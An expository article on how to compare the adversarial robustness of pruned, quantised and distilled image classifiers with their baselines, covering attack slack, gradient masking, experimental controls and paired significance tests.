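# Comparing the Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Neural Networks with Their Baselines

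## What is compared, and why the result can mislead

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Compression makes a network smaller or reduces the computation it needs, usually so that it fits on a phone, camera or other device with little memory. To test whether a compressed network is easier to fool than the larger one it replaces, its baseline, researchers attack both and count how many answers each still gets right. They have run this test often, and their results conflict, partly because of the test itself. A successful attack proves that a network fails on a given input, but an unsuccessful one may have missed an alteration that would have worked.

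### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a change too small to see that still altered a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a panda. The network labels one photograph "panda" but gives a wrong label to a second picture that a human cannot tell from the first.

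An attacker can make such a picture in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker then makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small steps of this kind.

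Robustness measurements mean little without limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole image with a picture of something else. A threat model sets those limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a common threat model for images, the attacker wants any wrong label, may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, and knows every weight in the network. The 8/255 is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. An attacker with full knowledge is called white-box, while a black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs or has no access to it at all. Carlini and colleagues concede that a limit on pixel changes matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it makes claims testable, and because a network that fails under such a narrow threat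 will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

### Four ways of changing a network

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. If four weights are 0.8, −0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, pruning the two smallest in magnitude gives 0.8, 0, 0.5 and 0, a sparsity of 50 per cent. Pruning can also remove whole filters, the small pattern detectors of an image network. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) ranked filters by the sum of their absolute weights, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and retrained the network.

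Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. For example, the weights 0.537 and 0.512 both become 0.5 when rounded to the nearest 0.1. Going from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers cuts memory to about a quarter. The common variants round the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for each input) as well as the weights.

In distillation, a small network, the student, learns from the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, instead of from labels. For a handwritten digit labelled "7", the teacher might give 80 per cent to "7" and 20 per cent to "1", and the student learns to reproduce both figures.

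Adversarial training does not shrink anything. It attacks the network during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway, so the altered panda goes back into the training set, still labelled "panda". In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\ell$ the loss. The norm under the maximum says that no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack such as PGD stands in for it.

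### True accuracy, measured accuracy and slack

Fix a threat model and a set of test inputs. The true robust accuracy of a network $f$, written $R(f)$, is the share of those inputs that $f$ classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The measured robust accuracy $R_A(f)$ is the share that $f$ still classifies correctly after one particular attack $A$. An input that survives every allowed perturbation also survives the one that $A$ happens to pick, so $R_A(f)$ can never fall below $R(f)$. The difference is the attack slack $s_A(f)$, the share of inputs on which a harmful perturbation exists and $A$ did not find it:

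$$R_A(f) = R(f) + s_A(f), \qquad s_A(f) \ge 0.$$

Only the left-hand side can be observed. Computing $R(f)$ by exhaustive search would mean testing every allowed perturbation of each image, and there are far too many. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ candidates, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined the same gap in terms of loss, as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack achieves, and named it obscurity. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two quantities are $1-R(f)$ and $1-R_A(f)$, and obscurity equals slack. They also point out that accuracy on a random sample of unaltered inputs can be too high or too low, with an error that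 shrinks as the sample grows, whereas accuracy under attack can only be too high, and using more test images does not reduce this error.

A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Uesato and colleagues re-examined one defence that cleans up each image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 75 per cent under a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples computed on another network (here the undefended one), but about 10 per cent under their own attack. A second defence, the winner of a public competition, fell from 75 per cent to zero.

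Now take a baseline $b$ and a compressed model $c$, and subtract:

$$R_A(c) - R_A(b) = \big[R(c) - R(b)\big] + \big[s_A(c) - s_A(b)\big].$$

The measured gain is the true gain plus the difference in slack between the two networks. The slack cancels only if it is the same on both, and using the same attack with the same settings does not guarantee this. The networks are different functions, so an attack that works well on one may work badly on the other.

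Some invented numbers make the danger concrete. Suppose that the baseline's true robust accuracy is 30 per cent and the compressed model's is 28, so compression has cost 2 points. The attack misses 3 points' worth of failures on the baseline and 12 on the compressed model:

| | True | Slack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Compressed model | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Difference | −2 | +9 | +7 |

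A researcher would report a gain of 7 points. Each measured figure is a valid upper bound on the true one, but their difference has the wrong sign. If the rows were swapped, a compressed model that is truly 2 points better would look 7 points worse, because the attack happened to be more effective against it.

The equation also shows that slack on the baseline can only make a measured gain too small, so the true gain is at least the measured gain minus $s_A(c)$. To trust a measured gain of 7 points, one needs reason to think the attack missed fewer than 7 points of failures on the compressed model. For a measured loss, the baseline's slack matters instead.

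### Gradient masking and its history

Slack has several causes, including simple ones such as too few attack steps, but gradient masking has misled researchers the longest. A gradient-based attack uses the local slope of the loss to find a perturbation that increases it. If the loss is flat around the input, or slopes the wrong way, the attack can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, distinguishes masking from true robustness using the decision boundary, the surface where the network's label changes. A truly robust network has its boundary further from the input, while masking may leave the boundary where it was and only stop the gradient from pointing towards it.

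In an early test case, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network on the output probabilities of another network of the same size, aiming for resistance to attacks rather than compression. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent. They attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign of a smoother, safer model.

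*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed that adversarial examples computed on a substitute network could get past defensive distillation without using the defended network's own gradients. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then explained why the defence had appeared to work. Defensive distillation divides the network's scores by a constant, the temperature, during training and leaves the division out afterwards. Training compensates by making the scores larger. Their average total size rose from 5.8 on an ordinary network to 482 on a distilled one, and at that size the output probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner put the division back for their attack, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images.

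When they ran the same modified attack on an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent of images, ten points lower than on the distilled network. This gap doesn't show that defensive distillation makes a network easier to fool, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. An attack adjusted to suit the ordinary network might have succeeded more often. They said themselves that the comparison was not entirely fair, and claimed only that the distilled network was no more secure.

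In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined unproven claims of white-box robustness for nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

Two of the broken defences resemble compression. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of a network's neurons at random on every run. Its designers had tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step and fixed a numerical fault in its computation. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

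The other defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a short row of ones and zeros, which in effect coarsely quantises the input. Combined with adversarial training, it had scored 80 per cent at that same budget, against 47 for adversarial training alone. A better attack cut the 80 to 30, turning an apparent gain of 33 points into a deficit of 17. If anything, the invented table above understates how misleading such a comparison can be.

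### How compression can mask gradients by accident

Thermometer encoding was meant as a defence, while quantisation may only be meant to fit a network on a phone, but the arithmetic is much the same. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero on every step and undefined at every edge. If a network rounds its activations, backpropagation from the loss to the pixels passes through this function, and the exact gradient carries no information. In binary networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, gradients can also vanish because the scores are so large.

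Setting some weights to zero leaves a network as smooth as it was before, but pruning is usually followed by retraining, which can produce masking even when nothing in the network's design suggests it. Gomes gives an example from two runs of adversarial training with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. One network kept 33.5 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 26 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. The other kept 73 per cent under FGSM but none under AutoAttack. A comparison by FGSM alone would have ranked the second network as more robust.

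Ordinary distillation also trains on soft probabilities, often with a temperature. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which likewise replaces a hard "7" with a softened label, can unintentionally mask gradients and inflate robustness estimates. Distillation could have the same effect, but whether it does in a given student network has to be tested.

Shen and colleagues report figures for all three kinds of compression. They attacked versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, that all classified roughly 88 to 90 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Their attacks included C&W, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and Salt&Pepper, which keeps adding black and white specks without using gradients.

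| ResNet-18 version | Accuracy under C&W (%) | Accuracy under Salt&Pepper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.23 | 31.67 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 87.90 | 44.84 |
| Pruned to 40% of its size | 38.43 | 16.73 |
| Same size, distilled from ResNet-34 | 70.82 | 61.57 |

The quantised network is almost as accurate under the C&W attack as on clean inputs. When the attack budget grew tenfold, the baseline's accuracy fell to 0.00 per cent, while the quantised network's stayed at 87.90 per cent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. When the attack does not use gradients, the quantised network's lead over the baseline shrinks from 74 points to 13, and for the larger ResNet-152, quantisation lowers accuracy under attack from 65.12 to 58.72 per cent. The pruned network goes from 24 points ahead of the baseline to 15 behind. The distilled network still leads by 30 points, which gradient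 masking alone cannot explain.

The right-hand column may not show the networks' true robustness, because a network may resist specks but not a faint change spread over the whole image, or the reverse. Random specks are also a crude way to search for changes that fool a network, so this column can overstate robustness too.

### Two live explanations

Compression may really change robustness. Rounding or deleting weights changes the network's function and moves its decision boundaries, which may end up closer to the inputs or further away. Some measured gains in robustness also hold up under further testing, as those from adversarial training have. Athalye and colleagues could not undermine the claims made for it, and when Uesato and colleagues tried a gradient-free attack on an adversarially trained network, it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images.

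Compression may change a network's actual robustness or only how well attacks work against it, and the published record does not settle which. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the experiments and found both harm and benefit reported for plain quantisation and for plain pruning. The studies in favour of pruning offered considerably more evidence than those against it, but neither of the two papers that reported gains from pruning without adversarial training gave results for PGD. Their gains may be real, but attacks that worked less well on the pruned networks would have produced the same figures. Without PGD results, we don't know how much, if at all, those figures overstate the pruned networks' robustness.

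## Choosing the models, the training runs and the sample size

Published experiments disagree partly because they use different baselines. Pavlitska and colleagues report that some experiments compared the compressed network with an ordinary uncompressed one, some with an adversarially trained one, and some with networks compressed by another method. They also note that the effect of pruning depends on whether the compressed network and its baseline have the same capacity. A pruned network can be less robust than the large network it came from and more robust than a small network trained from scratch, so experiments with different baselines can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

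### Four questions and their controls

The parent is the network before compression. A control is a baseline that differs from the compressed model only in the thing under test.

| Question | Control |
|---|---|
| Does compressing these weights change robustness? | The same parent or, if retraining followed compression, the parent with the same retraining |
| Is the compressed model a safe replacement for the one in use? | The parent exactly as it is in use |
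| Is compressing a large model better than training a small one? | A dense (unpruned) model of the same size, trained from scratch |
| Does compression preserve the robustness gained by adversarial training? | The adversarially trained parent with the same further training and, for a claim about a special method, a simple compression method at equal size |

Rounding the weights of a finished network involves no further training, so the original network is a good enough control. If a pruned network is retrained and the original is not, comparing them measures the combined effect of pruning and retraining.

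A company that wants to replace the model on its phones doesn't need to separate the effect of compression from that of extra fine-tuning. It needs to know the total change in robustness, so the right baseline is the model it runs now, not a parent with extra fine-tuning. The company should also compare results on individual inputs, because a replacement that is 1 point more robust overall can still fail on many inputs that the old model got right.

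### Extra training

How much the extra training matters is visible in one set of figures from Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They trained networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), compressed them, and then fine-tuned them for three more. The fine-tuning was either ordinary or adversarial, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Compression meant either removing filters to a sparsity of 80 per cent or rounding to 8-bit integers. These are their results for a small eight-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes:

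| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Measured robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, ordinary training | 90.49 | 4.26 |
| Parent, then adversarial fine-tuning | 85.37 | 77.53 |
| Pruned, then adversarial fine-tuning | 83.91 | 76.74 |
| Quantised, then adversarial fine-tuning | 84.93 | 79.43 |
| Parent, adversarial training throughout | 87.87 | 82.51 |

The pruned network scored 72 points higher than its ordinary parent but 0.8 points lower than the parent that had the same kind of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning accounts for the whole gain. The quantised network scored 1.9 points higher than the fine-tuned parent, a difference small enough that variation between training runs matters.

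Their tables include this control only for Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a quantised ResNet-18 reached 60.03 per cent after adversarial fine-tuning, while an uncompressed ResNet-18 trained adversarially throughout reached 57.22 per cent. Quantisation may have helped, or ordinary training followed by a little adversarial training may work better than adversarial training from the start when there are so few epochs. Testing an uncompressed ResNet-18 with the same fine-tuning would distinguish between these explanations.

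Extra training can also make compression look harmful. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues quantised the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network alone, its robust accuracy was 82.80 per cent, about the same as before. Three epochs of fine-tuning on unaltered images then cut it to 25.66 per cent. Anyone who compared only the original and final networks would wrongly attribute the 57-point loss to quantisation.

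The parent can also be a poor baseline because its own training went badly. In the appendix, an adversarially trained Wide ResNet has a robust accuracy of only 0.22 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of colour images. A version with 20 per cent sparsity and three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning reached 9.38 per cent, at almost the same clean accuracy. Adversarial training had barely worked on the baseline, so this roughly fortyfold difference can't be credited to pruning. Thorsteinsson and colleagues concede that the adversarial training was sub-optimal on this dataset. The figures also need some caution because the ordinary Wide ResNet's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is 69.50 per cent in the main table but 31.82 per cent in the appendix.

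Their main claim is about training time, and the evidence for it is better. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while adversarial fine-tuning took about 14 minutes for an uncompressed network and about 10 for a compressed one. For someone with little computing time, the right comparison is with the uncompressed network after full adversarial training, and on Fashion-MNIST the faster method ends 3 to 6 points below it.

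### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, built a dense control at every size. They pruned filters during adversarial training to shrink wide networks to narrower ones, and they also trained networks of the narrower widths from scratch, again adversarially. If the loss of a network trained from scratch was still falling at the end, they doubled its training time. Their measured robust accuracies for ResNets on CIFAR-10 include these (width 16 is a full ResNet-18):

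| Width | Dense, from scratch (%) | Pruned from twice the width (%) | Pruned from width 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.40 | 37.90 | 37.99 |
| 2 | 42.45 | 43.14 | 42.86 |
| 4 | 44.99 | 45.49 | 47.19 |
| 8 | 47.28 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

The pruned networks score higher than dense networks of the same size in every row, by 3.6 points at width 1 and by 0.4 to 2.2 points at the larger widths. The dense network of width 16 scored 49.31, and pruning it to width 1 lowered the score by 11 points.

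On MNIST the gap was very large because training small dense networks from scratch failed. Dense networks of widths 1 and 2 scored 11.35 per cent on both clean and attacked digits, which is what a network gets by predicting "1" every time. A network pruned from width 8 to width 1 scored 92.16 per cent under attack. It has the same number of filters in each layer as the dense network of width 1, so a network that small can be robust. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights and ten random seeds for training from scratch, and almost every run failed. Pruning is therefore useful for training small robust networks, but this result doesn't show that deleting weights makes a network robust, and a better method of training small networks might close the gap.

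In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, pruning to width 1 from widths 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave between 37.78 and 38.01 per cent, so the size of the parent hardly mattered. Shen and colleagues, however, pruned five ordinarily trained ResNets of different depths to equal sizes on Office-31, a collection of pictures of office objects. They concluded that a larger parent loses more robustness than a smaller one, even at the same final size.

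Their evidence is clear for domain shift, which means training on pictures from one source and testing on another. At 4.51 million parameters, the network pruned from ResNet-18 averaged 66.24 per cent on the unfamiliar sources. Those pruned from ResNet-34, -50, -101 and -152 averaged 29.86, 25.22, 24.10 and 20.06. Under attack the pattern is uneven. The table shows the networks pruned to 11.19 million parameters, the size of an unpruned ResNet-18:

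| Parent | Accuracy on unfamiliar sources (%) | Average under seven strong attacks (%) | Learning rate in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 62.65 | 49.06 | 0.001, cut at epoch 70 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.79 | 16.83 | 0.0001 throughout |
| ResNet-101 | 51.00 | 39.55 | 0.001, cut at epoch 70 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.80 | 9.25 | 0.0001 throughout |

Accuracy on unfamiliar sources falls steadily as the parent grows. Accuracy under attack does not, but it corresponds closely to the starting learning rate in the last column. ResNet-101 is between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in size and has the same kind of building block, yet its pruned version was far more accurate under attack than either of theirs. It was also the only one of the three with the higher starting learning rate. Four networks are too few to prove that the learning rate was the cause, but they are enough to show that the attack results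 do not isolate the effect of the parent's size.

Pruning networks to the same final size also means pruning the larger ones more heavily. To reach 11.19 million parameters, Shen and colleagues removed 47 per cent of ResNet-34's parameters and 81 per cent of ResNet-152's. Heavy pruning may cause the damage, whatever the original network's size.

The retraining schedule also complicates the result for their pruned ResNet-18, which scored 24 points higher than its parent under the C&W attack. The parent was trained for 100 epochs on the Amazon pictures at a learning rate of 0.0001. The pruned network was then trained for 100 more, starting at a rate ten times higher. Without a parent retrained in the same way, the 24-point difference could be due to pruning, to the retraining, or to an attack that worked less well on the retrained network.

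### Checkpoints, data and augmentation

During ordinary training, accuracy on new images tends to improve until the end. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, while the network keeps improving on its training images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, measured robust accuracy peaked at 56.8 per cent and ended at 48.6 per cent. When the researchers continued training a published ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent.

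Choosing checkpoints differently for the baseline and the compressed network can make compression appear to improve robustness when it hasn't. Suppose a researcher takes the final, overtrained checkpoint as the baseline, prunes it, fine-tunes it adversarially and keeps the best checkpoint of the pruned network. An improvement of several points might only recover robustness that the baseline lost to overtraining. A fair comparison therefore needs the same rule for choosing both checkpoints.

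Something similar had already happened with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6 per cent, measured at a checkpoint from before the decline. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain adversarial training, stopped at the best checkpoint, and got 57.7 per cent under the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent.

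Extra training data can also raise robust accuracy by several points. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18, and the robust accuracy of its best checkpoint rose from 53.3 to 59.8 per cent. If a compressed model is fine-tuned on extra data, its parent must be trained on the same data.

Data augmentation alters training images to make them more varied. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. At their best checkpoints the two networks scored 53.3 and 53.7 per cent, about the same as without augmentation. But both methods reduced the late decline to some degree, so augmentation can appear to help when networks are compared at the last epoch instead of at their best checkpoints. Augmentation may have affected one of the two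 studies that report gains from pruning without adversarial training. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned networks on augmented data before comparing them with the dense originals. Unless the originals had the same augmentation, it could explain part of the gain.

### Simple methods at equal size

A new compression method may preserve robustness well, but a simple one might do the same. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, were among the first to design a comparison around this problem. Their method, ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), combines pruning, quantisation and factorisation (replacing a matrix of weights by a product of sparser ones) with adversarial training. No existing method had the same aim, so they made their own controls:

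- ordinary training, then pruning, with no defence
- adversarial training with no compression
- adversarial training, then pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning
- adversarial training, then further adversarial training under a limit on the number of non-zero weights
- the prune-and-fine-tune recipe with low-rank factorisation instead of pruning

They compared these five with a 32-bit and an 8-bit version of ATMC on four image datasets. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and only 0.5 per cent of the weights left, the 32-bit version reached a measured robust accuracy of 48.75 per cent. This was 3.1 points above simple pruning with fine-tuning, which reached 45.69 per cent. The control that limited the number of weights during training reached 48.13 per cent. Most of the advantage over simple pruning was therefore available without ATMC's factorisation, which can account for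 only the remaining 0.6 points. A comparison with undefended pruning alone would not have shown this.

Gui and colleagues did not include a small dense network trained from scratch. Their experiments therefore compare ways of compressing an adversarially trained network, but do not show whether starting with a large network is better than training a small one. They also tested mainly with PGD at the settings they had used in training, so their ranking of the methods depends on how well that attack worked on each network.

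### Sparsity and bits

Equal size is hard to define when comparing pruning with quantisation, because a sparsity of 50 per cent and a halving of precision may save similar amounts of memory but affect the network differently. Thorsteinsson and colleagues matched the two methods by performance instead. They tried nine levels of sparsity and five levels of precision on Fashion-MNIST, and chose 80 per cent sparsity and 8 bits because the adversarially fine-tuned networks then performed about equally well. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods at similar performance, but it does not make the networks equal in size, and a match on one small network may not hold on a larger one.

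Sparsity can refer to the share of individual weights removed or the share of filters removed. If a researcher removes 80 per cent of the individual weights in a layer, 20 per cent remain. If they remove 80 per cent of the filters in two successive layers, the second layer keeps a fifth of its filters and each of those keeps a fifth of its inputs, so only 4 per cent of that layer's weights remain.

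A device storing scattered weights must also store their positions, which a simple count leaves out. Gui and colleagues calculated size as the number of non-zero weights times the bits in each, plus a little for the quantisation levels. By this measure the 8-bit version of ATMC is a quarter the size of the 32-bit one at the same sparsity. But if one weight in 200 survives, at random positions, recording each position takes about 9 bits even with ideal coding. Each surviving weight then takes 17 bits in the 8-bit version and 41 in the 32-bit one, so the 32-bit version is 2.4 times as large instead of four times. Anyone comparing models at equal size should state whether size means parameters, bits in storage or computation.

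### Sampling error when both networks see the same inputs

A difference between two fairly chosen networks may still be an accident of which test images the researcher used. Let $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the measured robust accuracies of the baseline and the compressed model, each on $n$ inputs. If the researcher drew a separate sample for each network, the standard error of the difference, its typical random error, would be

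$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}.$$

In practice both networks face the same images, and an image that defeats one often defeats the other. Such images say nothing about which network is better. Let $q_c$ be the share of inputs that only the compressed model gets right under attack, and $q_b$ the share that only the baseline gets right. The difference in accuracy is $q_c-q_b$, and its standard error is

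$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{(q_b+q_c)-(q_c-q_b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the baseline scores 45 per cent and the compressed model 46, and they disagree on 6 per cent of inputs. Then $q_c$ is 3.5 per cent and $q_b$ is 2.5 per cent.

| Test inputs | Difference (points) | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.77 |

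With 10,000 inputs, the difference is about four paired standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The unpaired formula makes the same result look like noise. With 1,000 inputs, even the paired calculation is inconclusive.

McNemar's test turns this into a significance test. Let $n_c$ be the number of inputs that only the compressed model gets right, and $n_b$ the number that only the baseline gets right. If the two networks are equally robust to the attack, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the quantity

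$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_c-n_b)^2}{n_c+n_b}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty. In the example with 10,000 inputs the counts are 350 and 250, and $\chi^2$ is 16.7. With 1,000 inputs they are 35 and 25, and it is 1.7. When there are only a few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

By the same arithmetic, a researcher needs about 4,700 images with pairing, or about 39,000 without it, to detect a true difference of 1 percentage point four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which is enough only with pairing.

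A paired comparison requires a record of which images each network got right under attack, but papers often print only totals. ATMC's 0.6-point lead over its closest control is less than one unpaired standard error on 10,000 images. If the two networks disagreed on 6 per cent of the images, the lead would be about two and a half paired standard errors. The totals don't show how often the networks disagreed, so readers can't tell which figure is more accurate.

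Shen and colleagues used a much smaller sample. Their accuracies under attack rise in steps of 0.356 percentage points, which implies 281 images. Under the Salt&Pepper attack, the quantised ResNet-152 classified only 18 fewer images correctly than the original. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if there were 84 or fewer images that one network classified correctly and the other did not. Their larger gaps, such as the distilled network's 30-point lead, are far too large to be sampling error.

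### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test treats the two networks as fixed, so it can show that this pruned network is more robust to the attack than this parent on images of this kind, but not that pruning would help again if someone trained a new parent with a different random seed. A new seed would change the starting weights and the order of the training images. Adding test images doesn't address this, because it only makes the comparison of the same two networks more precise.

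Variation between runs can easily exceed sampling error, which is at most half a percentage point on 10,000 test images. Thorsteinsson and colleagues trained their small Fashion-MNIST networks three times each. Adversarially trained networks that they pruned and did not fine-tune scored 14.40 per cent on average, with a spread of 5.47 points. The spread was 10.61 points for quantised ones with ordinary fine-tuning.

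For a claim about a method, the training run is the unit to count. With $k$ independent runs of each kind and standard deviations $s_b$ and $s_c$ between runs, the standard error of the difference in averages is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{runs}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2+s_c^2}{k}}.$$

With adversarial fine-tuning, the quantised Fashion-MNIST network was 1.9 points ahead of the parent. If the published spreads of 0.59 and 1.17 points are standard deviations over three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.76 points, and the lead is 2.5 standard errors. Three runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that a difference this large is still compatible with chance. The pruned network's deficit of 0.8 points is about half a standard error.

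A better design is to train several parent networks, compress each one, and measure the difference in robustness between each compressed model and its own parent. Differences among parents mostly cancel, as differences among images do in a paired test. If the compressed models are retrained, each parent also needs an uncompressed control that gets the same retraining. If the runs are independent and the standard deviation between runs is 1 point for each kind of network, eight runs of each kind bring the standard error of the difference in means down to half a point.

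### Picking the winner on the test set

Researchers usually test a compressed model at several sparsities and report the best result, which random error has probably inflated. Suppose pruning has no effect at any of nine sparsities from 10 to 90 per cent, and the measured difference from the baseline has an independent random error of 1 point at each. The largest of the nine differences will average about 1.5 points above zero. A standard test that treats this result as the only one will therefore find a significant gain far too often.

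The usual remedy is to choose the sparsity, the checkpoint and the other settings on a separate validation set, and to use the test set only once. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, chose the checkpoint of a ResNet-18 on those, and measured a robust accuracy of 53.1 per cent on the test set. Choosing on the test set gave 53.3 per cent, an inflation of only 0.2 points, but the inflation can be larger when results fluctuate. With the 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy varied by several points from one late epoch to the next, and the 59.8 per cent is the highest value on the test set during training. Ye and colleagues also chose their checkpoints on the test set, by the average loss on clean and attacked images. They did so for both the dense and the pruned networks, which makes the comparison fairer but still leaves leads of half a point in doubt.

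Choosing the sparsity on a validation set removes the bias from picking a result that was high by chance, but it doesn't remove attack slack, the amount by which a weak attack overstates robustness. Picking the sparsity with the highest measured robustness favours networks on which the attack works badly as well as networks that are robust. If an attack fails on the validation images because of gradient masking, it will fail on the test images too, and the false gain will appear in both measurements.

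## Choosing a measure when clean accuracy differs

Compressing a network or training it adversarially usually changes its clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 published adversarially trained image networks with ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network. When two networks differ this much in clean accuracy, reasonable measures of robustness can rank them in opposite orders.

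### Five measures on the same images

Suppose a researcher tests two networks on 1,000 images. The baseline gets 90 per cent of the unaltered images right and 45 per cent under attack. The compressed model gets 80 and 44 per cent. For each network an image has one of three outcomes: the network gets it wrong from the start, gets it right until the attack succeeds, or still gets it right after the attack. This invented table counts the images with each pair of outcomes:

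| | Compressed: survives | Compressed: attack succeeds | Compressed: wrong from the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: survives | 400 | 40 | 10 | 450 |
| Baseline: attack succeeds | 38 | 302 | 110 | 450 |
| Baseline: wrong from the start | 2 | 18 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 360 | 200 | 1,000 |

An image that a network gets wrong from the start counts as a failure under attack, because the attacker can simply leave it alone. Both networks first got 780 images right (400 + 40 + 38 + 302). With $a$ for clean accuracy and $r$ for measured robust accuracy, the five measures are:

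| Measure | Baseline | Compressed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on all inputs, $r$ | 45% | 44% | How often is the network right under attack? |
| Robust accuracy among inputs it first got right | 50% | 55% | How often does a correct answer survive? |
| Fall from clean to robust accuracy, $a-r$ | 45 points | 36 points | What share of all inputs does the attack spoil? |
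| Ratio of robust to clean accuracy, $r/a$ | 50% | 55% | How much of the clean accuracy is left? |
| Survival on inputs that both first got right | 56.4% | 56.2% | Which network is harder to fool where both work? |

The compressed model's robust accuracy is 1 point lower than the baseline's on all inputs, and about the same on the images that both models classify correctly without an attack. Its ratio of robust to clean accuracy is 5 points higher, and its drop from clean to robust accuracy is 9 points smaller.

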